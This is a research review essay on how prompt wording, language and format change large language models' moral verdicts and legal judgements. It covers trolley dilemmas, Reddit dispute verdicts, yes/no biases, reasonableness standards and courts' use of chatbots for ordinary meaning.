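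Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, retested GPT-4o with the original prompt and three variations. When given the original prompt, which asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes in 14% of runs and no about as often, and it refused or gave no clear answer in the other 69%. Changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" made no difference. But GPT-4o said yes every time when the prompt described the dilemma instead of just naming it, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". GPT-4o-mini, which also doesn't reason before answering, said yes every time even to the original prompt. GPT-4o therefore differed from the reasoning models on this dilemma mostly because it often didn't give a clear answer.

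Himmelreich blames the refusals on the words "Should I", which ask for advice. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o always answered the version with the full description, which also contained those words.

In an older and much smaller model, new labels alone changed the result. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked models whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran the test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 50,000 scenarios and got nearly identical preferences. When they renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose (B) or gave an invalid answer almost every time, and its apparent preferences about whom to save almost entirely reversed. The original procedure spread the types of people unevenly between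 the two positions, so a model that always picks (B) would seem to prefer whichever type appeared there more often.

### Retelling everyday disputes

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and strangers decide who was in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each post at a temperature of 0.4. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or reply that they needed more information.

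Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two changed the point of view, one by retelling the post in the third person and the other by keeping the first person but removing the forum's slang. The other six added a line meant to persuade, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

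A flip is a case where changing the prompt produces a different verdict from the most common one in three runs of the original post. The table gives the flip rates, and its last row shows how often those three runs did not all agree.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive lines | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
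| Changed point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| No change (three runs not unanimous) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |

The last row gives the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its verdict when the same prompt is repeated. This can happen whenever the temperature is above zero, so an 8% flip rate after an edit means little if the verdict flips about as often without one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had no effect beyond this noise, but that changes in point of view clearly had one.

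The conclusion about point of view is safe, but the one about surface edits is doubtful because the noise floor and the flip rate are measured differently. A post counts towards the noise floor if any of three runs on the same text differed, but it counts as a flip only if one run on the edited text differs from the original majority verdict. If a model is split between two verdicts on a post, one more run of the same text would differ from the majority only a third to two-thirds as often as three runs would fail to agree. For GPT-4.1, rerunning the same text would therefore change at most about 2.6% of verdicts, well below the 7.3% that changed after surface edits, so some supposedly harmless edits probably did change its verdicts.

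To find out which posts were fragile, the researchers ran 200 of them 15 times each and computed a normalised entropy, which measures how widely the verdicts spread:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

*K* is the number of possible verdicts, here five, and *pₖ* is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. The result is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs are split equally among the five. If the verdict is against the narrator in 12 runs and against the other party in 3, the result is 0.31. The averages ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3.

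Models' verdicts were more likely to flip after Gemini rewrote a post if they had also varied more across repeated runs of the original (higher entropy). To avoid using the same run twice, the researchers calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 in the results section, though the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. The predicted chance of a flip was 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4. Researchers can therefore find many of the fragile cases just by repeating the original question.

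The versions with a changed point of view also had different instructions and labels such as "in the wrong" or "at fault", whereas the forum version asked whether the writer was "the asshole" and offered the forum's own labels. Some of the 24.3% may therefore come from the new question rather than the new narrator.

### Changing only the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the post fixed and changed how they asked for the verdict. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first, another moved the instructions into the system prompt, and a third sent the post with no instructions. They tested these prompts on 1,200 texts, some original and some rewritten.

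Verdicts from the structured prompts, which all asked for one of the listed verdicts, matched only 67.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55. On the unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. Models also differed in which changes affected their verdicts. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent when nothing changed.

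The paper says that the choice of instructions matters more than anything else it tested, but this isn't clear for the structured prompts. Their flip rate was about 22% in the sample of 1,200 texts, slightly below the 24.3% for point of view in the full set. The sample also had a larger share of verdicts that change easily, which would raise its flip rate. It contained equal numbers of four verdicts, while more than half the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable.

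The researchers expected that models which reason at length might depend less on the instructions, so they repeated the test on o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking. These models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Three showed their reasoning, and 45.8% of the 9,831 reasoning traces included some checking, such as testing a conclusion against the facts or considering another reading. For scenarios that prompted checking under every set of instructions, the verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for scenarios that never prompted it.

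Different models tended to check on the same scenarios, which suggests that hard cases cause both the checking and the disagreement. We therefore can't infer that checking makes verdicts worse, but the result does show that a verdict with a long, careful-looking trace can still change when the prompt does.

### Leaning towards "no" and towards inaction

When a model answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?", the answer may reflect a judgement against reporting, a bias towards inaction (which psychologists call omission bias), or a bias towards the word "no". Asking "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" helps to separate these. Answers of "no" to both questions contradict each other, while consistent advice to keep quiet might reflect omission bias.

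*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 people and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no" even when the question had been reworded so that "yes" was the equivalent answer.

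The second experiment repeated the test with new participants and reworded dilemmas, and the third used situations from the same Reddit forum. The biases appeared both times. The fourth compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for a cause. The version tuned as a chatbot had both biases, but the original pretrained model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training causes the biases, at least in Llama. Researchers could make this comparison because the weights were open.

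Huang tested ten newer models and found that a bias towards "no" was not a general trait. A yes/no question mixes the effects of the word "yes", its position and the act of agreeing. To separate them, Huang asked either whether the model approved or whether it opposed, put "yes" first or last, and in another set of questions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and a separate bias of 0.21 towards whichever option came last. With neutral labels, it showed almost no preference for agreeing or disagreeing.

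GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off had the reverse problem. Its yes/no answers looked nearly unbiased, with a total pull of 0.08, but with neutral labels it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming the proposition in the question. A study that balanced only "yes" and "no" would have missed this bias. Reasoning greatly reduced Sonnet 4.5's bias, but it barely changed Luna's yes/no result and reduced its pull towards affirming to 0.22. A single correction for "yes–no bias" would not work for both models.

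### Forced choices and open answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues objected to testing models' values and opinions with a list of permitted answers, because most people who ask a chat model for advice don't give it one. According to Oh and Demberg's summary, they found that models could answer differently when asked directly whether they supported something than when given a situation and asked how to handle it. Röttger and colleagues proposed testing models with open questions closer to real use.

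Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested a prompt without instructions. The models gave no verdict in 21% of replies and blamed the narrator in 9.2%, compared with 38.2% when the prompt asked for a verdict first. Overall, 55% of the verdicts changed. But the model that sorted the replies to the prompt without instructions into categories matched human raters only about half the time, and it chose "no verdict" at least twice as often as they did. It was much more accurate at identifying whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the drop in blame is better supported than the 55% figure.

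Huang got a very different result using free-text answers. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5% contained a clear choice. Two separate models labelled the replies and agreed on 99.3% of those they both scored. For a typical model, the stance in these replies correlated at 0.87 with the stance in its numerical ratings.

Huang removed the answer labels but still asked for a decision between two courses, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva also removed the request for a verdict, leaving only the post. A model can easily pick a course when asked to choose, yet give sympathy and practical tips when someone describes a quarrel. Forced choice distorts answers to a request for a decision much less than answers to a post alone.

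### The language of the prompt

Translating a question changes its wording but is meant to keep its meaning. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They measured how well the models' verdicts matched human labels using an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match.

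A lower score in Hindi could reflect a poor translation or labels that came from English speakers. So the team included UniMoral, a set of dilemmas judged by speakers of each language. The models still did best in English, at 0.75, followed by Spanish at 0.63, Chinese at 0.62, Russian at 0.57, Arabic at 0.47 and Hindi at 0.32. On a set of Chinese dilemmas with Chinese labels, the models scored highest on the Russian translation, at 0.51, but only slightly higher than in English, Chinese and Spanish.

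The low Hindi score shows that the models failed to reproduce Hindi speakers' judgements, but the scores don't measure how often a model changes its verdict between languages. If Hindi and English speakers disagree about a case, a model that gives the same verdict in both languages will match only one group, while a model that follows local opinion will change its verdict and match both. The study included no closed models.

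People disagree about whether a verdict should stay the same when the question is translated. A user who asks in Hindi about a duty to parents may expect an answer that reflects Indian family life, but it would be odd if the language alone decided whether a killing was justified. The language of a legal question may also suggest which country's law applies, so researchers who want to test only the effect of language need to name the jurisdiction.

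### Changes that carry moral information

Flip rates are evidence of a fault only if the change should have made no difference to the verdict. Reordering the options or replacing "Case 1" with "(A)" clearly should make none, but this is less certain for surface edits. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's examples, the edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict, as a person might reasonably do.

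The persuasive lines are harder still to classify. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator's conduct, so a judge can reasonably consider it. A report that friends agree with the narrator is weaker evidence, and a model that changes its verdict because of it may be showing sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. But the models did not always side with narrators who defended themselves. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when the post ended by asking whether he was at fault, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead.

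A change in wording can also change the question without changing the facts. Himmelreich treats "Should I?" and "Is it morally permissible?" as equivalent, but many philosophers think an act can be permissible without being what a person ought to do. GPT-4o-mini never said that the user should push the man off the footbridge when the prompt described the case, yet it called pushing him permissible in 92% of runs. Those answers could be consistent, but they may also mean very little, since on the trolley problem this model said "yes" even after Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Lawyers similarly separate whether a driver was negligent from whether he must pay damages, because a careless driver who harms nobody usually owes nothing.

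*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of change in one test, which pairs 200 short moral cases with slightly edited versions. In half the pairs the edit should reverse the verdict, as when someone puts sugar rather than shampoo in a woman's coffee, so a model that never changes its answer would fail these pairs. In the other half the verdict should stay the same.

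The team tried ten prompt templates on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The simplest asked only for a verdict, while others gave the model a role, supplied five worked examples, or told it to correct its first answer. With its most stable template, GPT-4.1 was about 2 percentage points less accurate on the edited cases than on the originals. With the self-correction template, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 9 points higher on the edited cases, but only because it had done badly on the originals.

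The choice of template mattered more when the cases were harder. On brief everyday cases with two possible labels, Gemini's three best templates all scored 92–93%. On longer Reddit disputes with five labels, its best template scored 60% and the next best 49%. The 60% template used worked examples from the same collection as the test, which may have taught the model how that forum assigns blame. The two longest templates, which took the model through several stages, scored worst overall on the moral tests. However, the team ran them on fewer cases, and the program that extracted the labels may have misread some long replies. The team also ran each prompt only once per case, so the study doesn't measure how much scores vary between repeated runs.

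### Whether there is a stable judgement to measure

Researchers disagree about what this instability means. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements cannot stand, and that Llama 2's reversals show a lack of moral reasoning in the car scenarios. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that the form of the task helps produce the verdict, so a benchmark may not be measuring a stable disposition. Huang argues that a single yes/no question is a poor instrument, and that better instruments agree with one another. Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend partly on the questionnaire, without concluding that people have no opinions.

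Huang's evidence is strong within its limits. Across the equivalent rating questions, a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, much less than the largest yes/no biases. Numerical ratings, balanced yes/no questions and free text also produced similar rankings of the dilemmas. We would not expect this agreement if the answers were only reactions to words and positions.

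But a correlation of 0.87 across eighteen well-known dilemmas still allows opposite verdicts on the close ones, where Huang found the largest biases. Averaging doesn't solve this, because it produces a number even when a model's choice depends heavily on the order of the options. The imaginary model that chose an action every time it came first and only 2 times in 10 when it came second would average 0.6, which reflects the mix of prompts more than any preference.

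Whether a model has a stable verdict seems to depend on the case. GPT-4o refused to endorse pushing the man off the footbridge in at least 97% of runs under each of Himmelreich's four prompts, so its verdict on that dilemma was stable, whatever produced it. On the trolley problem, its answer changed with the prompt. Readers can tell a stable verdict from one that depends on the prompt only if researchers publish the result for each question form along with the average.

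Even a well-measured average has limited use outside research, because a person with a dilemma usually asks once, in their own words, and gets the verdict that wording produces.

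## Legal concepts tested against ordinary people

Researchers who compare a model's moral verdicts with a survey have to decide whose answers count, but for some legal questions the law already specifies ordinary people. US judges often give a disputed word in a statute or contract its ordinary meaning, which is how an ordinary speaker would understand it. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that the most useful way to find that meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Courts also ask whether someone acted reasonably, and the answer usually depends at least partly on what ordinary people do or think others should do.

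Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, defines compliance in advance. A standard, such as the requirement that a grocery store take reasonable care to clean up spills, leaves this to judgement. No statute sets a time limit for cleaning up a spill, so a court might consider how long most stores take, how long they ought to take, and how busy the store was.

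### Twenty-five reasonable quantities

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked people and models to put numbers on 25 such standards, including how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how many days the government can detain an immigrant before removal. Thirteen questions came from a 2018 survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who found that people's idea of a reasonable amount tends to fall between the average and the ideal. To see whether models leaned towards the ideal, the team asked roughly half of its 500 participants for ideal amounts, so the main comparison uses answers from about 250 people.

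The 26 models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All dated from 2024 or 2025, and eight were open-weight. Each model answered every question 20 times through an API at temperature 1, which gave up to 520 answers per question. The team removed extreme answers from both groups and then ran three statistical tests.

The Brown–Forsythe test checks whether groups differ in spread by comparing how far, on average, each group's answers lie from that group's median. People and models differed in spread on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were closer together.

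The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects differences in level, spread or shape between two sets of answers. At every possible cut-off, it compares the share of people's answers at or below that value with the share of models' answers, then reports the largest gap. For a lawyer's hourly fee, that gap was 75 percentage points. The test found differences on 23 questions.

The Brunner–Munzel test checks whether one group tends to give higher answers than the other. It estimates the probability that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human answer, counting a tie as half, so 50% means that neither group tends to answer higher. The models tended to give higher or lower answers than people did on 19 questions.

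None of the tests found a difference on the questions about construction delays and a co-worker's inappropriate comments. Patel and colleagues conclude that models broadly track human judgement, because most of the differences on the other questions were moderate. They add that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one. That is hard to accept for detention, where the median answer was 10 days for people and 90 for models.

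The table gives the results the team considered most worrying. The last two columns show the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. Half of the answers lie within this distance of the median.

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median | Chance that a model's answer is higher | People's spread | Models' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant detention (days) | 10 | 90 | 94% | 8 | 60 |
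| Wait for a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 79% | 4 | 4 |
| Police traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 66% | 3 | 0 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 17% | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again (%) | 50 | 30 | 29% | 25 | 10 |
| Ban on working for a competitor (months) | 6 | 12 | 78% | Not listed | Not listed |

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards the government and corporations, but some of their other results point the opposite way. The models gave lower figures than people did for the price of a permit to demonstrate in a city park and for the acceptable number of data breaches at technology companies. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not design the questions to detect such a lean.

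Another explanation is that the models were recalling law rather than favouring the government. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, the same as the models' median answer. Few survey participants would know this. Even if the models were reporting this rule, their answers would still be a poor guide to what ordinary people consider reasonable.

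The answers about landlords fit this explanation too. Nearly all the models' answers were 24 hours, a period that California and some other states set by statute. Patel and colleagues say that in such cases the models treat a standard like a rule. The result also resembles the "correct answer" effect found in psychology experiments, but here models from different companies agreed with each other.

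The paper lists the median absolute deviation for 22 questions. The models had a smaller spread than people on 13, the same spread on four and a larger spread on five, including detention.

### One figure for 26 models

The pooled results don't show how any particular model answered the question about detention, though a user who asks it gets an answer from only one model. Some models may always have answered 30 days and others 180, in which case the user's answer depends on which model they chose. Or each model may have varied from run to run, in which case the answer depends on chance. Pooling also gives the small Llama 3.1 8B as much weight as Claude Opus 4.1, and gives Anthropic's six models three times the weight of xAI's two.

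The pooled figures still allow some conclusions about individual models. The figure for detention was 94%, so at most three of the 26 models could have tended to give lower answers than people. For the traffic stop it was 66%, so as many as 17 models could have done so.

The tests also treat all answers to a question as independent, although each model gave about 20 of them. This makes the differences look more certain than they are, so the size of each gap is more informative than the number of significant results.

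The same caution applies to the finding that models answered more like men, white people, people over 44 and graduates. The team treated each group's 25 answers as a profile and measured how similar the profiles were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The largest difference was between graduates, at 0.706, and people without a bachelor's degree, at 0.687. The significance tests used respondents simulated by drawing answers at random, and simulating more of them would make even a tiny gap significant. Among the real participants, demographic groups differed on only three questions.

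Unlike the people, the models were also told not to provide "any reasoning or thinking" and to give only a number. This made the answers easy to extract, but it may have favoured familiar figures such as 24 hours or $50 and so narrowed the spread. It probably affected some models more than others, since DeepSeek R1 normally reasons before it answers, while a model without that step can only reason in the answer itself. The team did not repeat the survey without the instruction, so its effect is unknown. The people also answered quickly, averaging under seven minutes for the whole survey, or about 16 seconds per question.

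### The reasonable person in three experiments

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, relied less on absolute numbers. He repeated three published studies using models including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In two, he checked whether changing a detail moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's. He ran each experiment with and without personas, which told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education.

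One study concerned negligence, which textbooks often explain by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent. The legal scholar Christopher Jaeger had found that people care more about whether others take the precaution. On a 21-point scale, they rated failure to take a precaution 4.98 points more negligent if 90% of people took it than if 10% did. Whether the precaution cost less than the harm it would be expected to prevent made a difference of only 1.11 points, which could have been due to chance.

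Like people, all the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to common practice than to cost. But the models' average effects were much larger than the human ones, at 9.71 points for common practice and 4.41 for cost. Without the invented personas, the effect of cost was 6.75 points, about six times the human figure.

Another study tested a puzzle about consent in which a customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give it to charity. The shop assistant lies either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought the customer had consented more fully when told that lie. This contradicts the usual legal view that lies undermine consent more when they matter more. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern for consent, but the average difference was 0.35 on a seven-point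 scale, compared with 1.04 for people. The models also rated consent much lower than people did in both cases, as Llama 2 had in the experiments by Almeida and colleagues. Arbel suggests that safety training may be responsible, but his design couldn't test this.

The remaining study asked about a $2.99 fee that appeared only in the small print after the seller had promised no fees. People thought a court was quite likely to enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and considered it unfair. All eight models also rated enforceability highest, consent second and fairness lowest. Five models gave ratings closer to those of lay people and three gave ratings closer to those of legally trained respondents, but this split could easily be due to chance.

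Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. This limits their use in court, where a jury has to decide whether a defendant was negligent, not just which of two defendants was more negligent. The models could have done better because they were familiar with the original studies, which were all published by 2021. Running each version of a story in a separate conversation stops a model from adjusting one answer to fit another, but doesn't remove what it learned in training.

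### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

In 2024 a US appeals court heard a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and described doing so in a separate opinion. He argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to gossip magazines and comment threads.

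Newsom returned to the idea in a case about whether someone threatened with a gun had been "physically restrained". *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) reports that he suggested whatever repeated answers have in common might reveal the "common core" of a word's meaning. He described models as a possible supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools. Miller proposes generating many answers and sorting them into categories to find aspects of the dispute that a judge has missed. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) recounts that Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's highest court used ChatGPT to check a claim about common knowledge. He asked whether a dog would come to harm if left in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat.

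Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether learning from a vast amount of text is enough to make a model good at judging how ordinary people understand words. They used 138 short insurance disputes that about 1,340 people had already judged, with roughly 30 judgements per dispute. In one, a policy covers damage to "car accessories", and an accident damages a satellite navigation device in the car. The model had to answer yes or no on whether the policy covers the loss, considering how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory".

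The team tested GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. Several were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The team asked about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes or no" or listed the answers as A and B. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policy covered the loss, or that it did not.

On the plain yes/no version, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 92% of the disputes, and three of those gave the same answer to every dispute. The paper compares them to stopped clocks, since they can be right about some disputes without assessing them. Only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute produced the same verdict across all nine versions.

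That last figure makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. It gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine versions for 68 of the 138 disputes, far more than most of the smaller models. Some versions were also confusing, such as those asking whether the model disagreed that the policy did *not* cover the loss, which the paper concedes is hard even for people. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the verdicts were unanimous for only a third of the combinations.

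To compare models with people, the team subtracted each model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered" and checked how well this score predicted the share of people who said "covered". On its best version of the question, GPT-4's score explained 60% of the variation between disputes (R² = 0.60). The large instruction-trained Llama reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27. When the team used the human data to choose the best cut-off for GPT-4's score, the model predicted the majority verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

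Purushothama and colleagues consider an error rate of about one in six too high. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) asked 4,533 non-lawyers and 2,373 lawyers about the disputed words in 180 cases where judges claimed to follow the plain meaning. The courts had chosen the majority's interpretation in about four cases out of five. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with most lay people on 78% of Martínez's cases. They conclude that judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time, while Martínez concludes that the model does about as well as the courts. Both conclusions fit the figures, but a court that relies on the model doesn't remove its own errors, and may mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

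Other studies asked models Hart's question of what counts as a vehicle and compared their answers with a survey that Tobia published in 2020. *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (Engel and McAdams, 2024) ran each prompt 100 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo, arguing that a distribution of answers is better evidence than the model's single best answer. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play 2,835 people matched to the survey's participants and found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of answers. This is one of the closest matches in the literature, but it covers only one word, and the survey is well known.

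### Recovering a hidden contract term

When a contract doesn't say what happens in some situation, a court may have to fill the gap. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, created such gaps by hiding one clause in a real contract. They then described a dispute that the clause would settle and offered four possible outcomes. Because they knew what the parties had written, they could mark the answers right or wrong.

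In one contract, between a rapper and his booking agency, a hidden clause let the agency keep its commission if a show didn't take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. The dispute arose when the rapper cancelled a show after a fall. Only 32% of lay readers predicted that the agency would get its full commission, while the leading models did so more than 90% of the time. Across three contracts, the average was 55% for 465 lay readers, 59% for 48 lawyers and judges, and 88% for six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

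The models could have succeeded by knowing what such contracts usually say, without using the text they were given. When Arbel and Hoffman gave them only each contract's title, accuracy fell to 68%. It fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing for the rapper's contract, but did not fall at all for the other two. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success comes from general expectations about deals and the rest from the wording of the particular contract.

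The models averaged a similar 87% on a second set of 119 contracts, mostly filed in 2026. They were right about 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market practice, but only 60% of the time when the clause went against that practice. All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a common default. A judge who consulted several models about an unusual contract could therefore get the same wrong answer from all of them.

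### Why the findings differ

*Generative Gap Filling* and *Prompting from the bench* are compatible because they measured different things. Purushothama and colleagues measured agreement with ordinary people, while Arbel and Hoffman measured recovery of what the parties wrote. Lay readers recovered it only 55% of the time, so a model that imitated them perfectly would have scored 55%, not 88%. Knowledge of commercial practice helps a model reconstruct a deal, but it could mislead a model asked to report how a lay person reads a word. The detention answers may be an example.

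The models also came from different generations. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the others in *Prompting from the bench* were much smaller than current chat models. The team chose them to find out what learning from text achieves with little further training. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned, but its answers still diverged from people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports the same tendency among leading commercial models, which sometimes still give an implausible answer to a yes/no question. A newer model may therefore be consistently wrong about what most people think, and judges could find its errors harder to notice than those of a model that keeps changing its answer.

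Part of the difference comes from the prompts. Purushothama and colleagues deliberately varied the wording of their questions. Arbel tested models with and without personas, and Arbel and Hoffman shuffled the answer options, but neither study reworded its questions as widely, so their results could be less stable than they appear. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks*, a 2026 study of three leading models, rewrote legal problems in the words of a calm or distressed lay person. One model hardly changed its answers, while others were significantly affected, so a robustness test on one model is weak evidence about another.

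### Whether courts should ask a model at all

Better models would not resolve every objection. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the idea that models can make judging more objective. They argue that a judge who consults a model still makes discretionary choices, and that applying a legal term always involves a value judgement. They also argue that crowdsourcing the meaning of law has no democratic legitimacy, and that a model that perfectly reproduced ordinary people's understanding would only make this problem clearer.

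Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), a group of linguists and legal scholars, found evidence for the concern about discretion when they made small changes to Newsom's own questions and got the opposite answers. A lawyer could do the same and show the court only the favourable result. Kruse proposes fixing the prompt in advance, and Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the parties name a model in the contract. Both would make it harder to pick a prompt or model for the answer it gives, but someone still has to choose one, and that choice can affect who wins.

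Arbel replies that judges already guess what ordinary people think. In a well-known case about a Pepsi advertisement that seemed to offer a fighter jet, the judge ruled, without surveying anyone, that no reasonable person would have taken it as an offer. Arbel would have judges consult models as they consult dictionaries, so that a judge who departs from the lay view has to explain why. Arbel thereby accepts Pruss and Allen's point that the final decision involves values. But his proposal works only if the model's answers match the lay view, and his own results show that models often get the strength of that view wrong.

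The objection about legitimacy applies equally to surveys, and to any judge who defers to ordinary meaning. It is strongest for statutes, because legislators have authority that a sample of internet users or a model does not. It seems weaker for contracts, where the court mainly tries to find out what two parties agreed.

A term may also have no single ordinary meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that critics usually ask whether a model can supply the correct meaning, not whether there is only one. In Martínez's experiment, about a quarter of participants typically preferred the other interpretation, even though judges had treated the meaning as plain. A judge who receives only "yes, the policy covers it" from a model would not learn of that disagreement.

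## Models asked to decide legal cases

Some researchers have asked models to decide legal cases themselves, a step beyond telling a judge what a word in a policy means. The work has practical interest because courts and arbitrators are already trying AI tools. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which reports a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, mentions surveys in which most US federal judges said they use AI in some way. It also mentions an AI-driven platform that the American Arbitration Association developed for private disputes.

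### The same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models decide the same case the same way each time, as a litigant would expect of a judge. They took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which two judges outvoted a third. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, about 665 words in all. They told o1 to argue both sides equally well, not to hint at the result, and to change the names, because the published opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data.

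GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then answered each question 20 times through an API. The researchers used fixed versions of the models, set the temperature to 0 and, where they could, fixed other sources of chance such as GPT-4o's random seed. Each model reasoned step by step, and a second request asked it to name the party that should win. The measure was simple:

stability = (runs that chose the more frequent winner) ÷ (all runs)

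If 14 runs favour one party and 6 the other, stability is 70% and test-retest agreement is 56%. With only two parties, stability can't fall below 50%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if its stability was below 100%. By this definition, Claude was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini on 50.4%.

The definition is strict, and the rate it gives depends on the number of runs. If a model picks the less favoured party 5% of the time, the chance of seeing that choice at least once is 64% in twenty runs (1 − 0.95²⁰) but only 23% in five. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions with stability just under 100%, so part of their gap from Claude comes from questions on which they gave the same answer in nearly every run.

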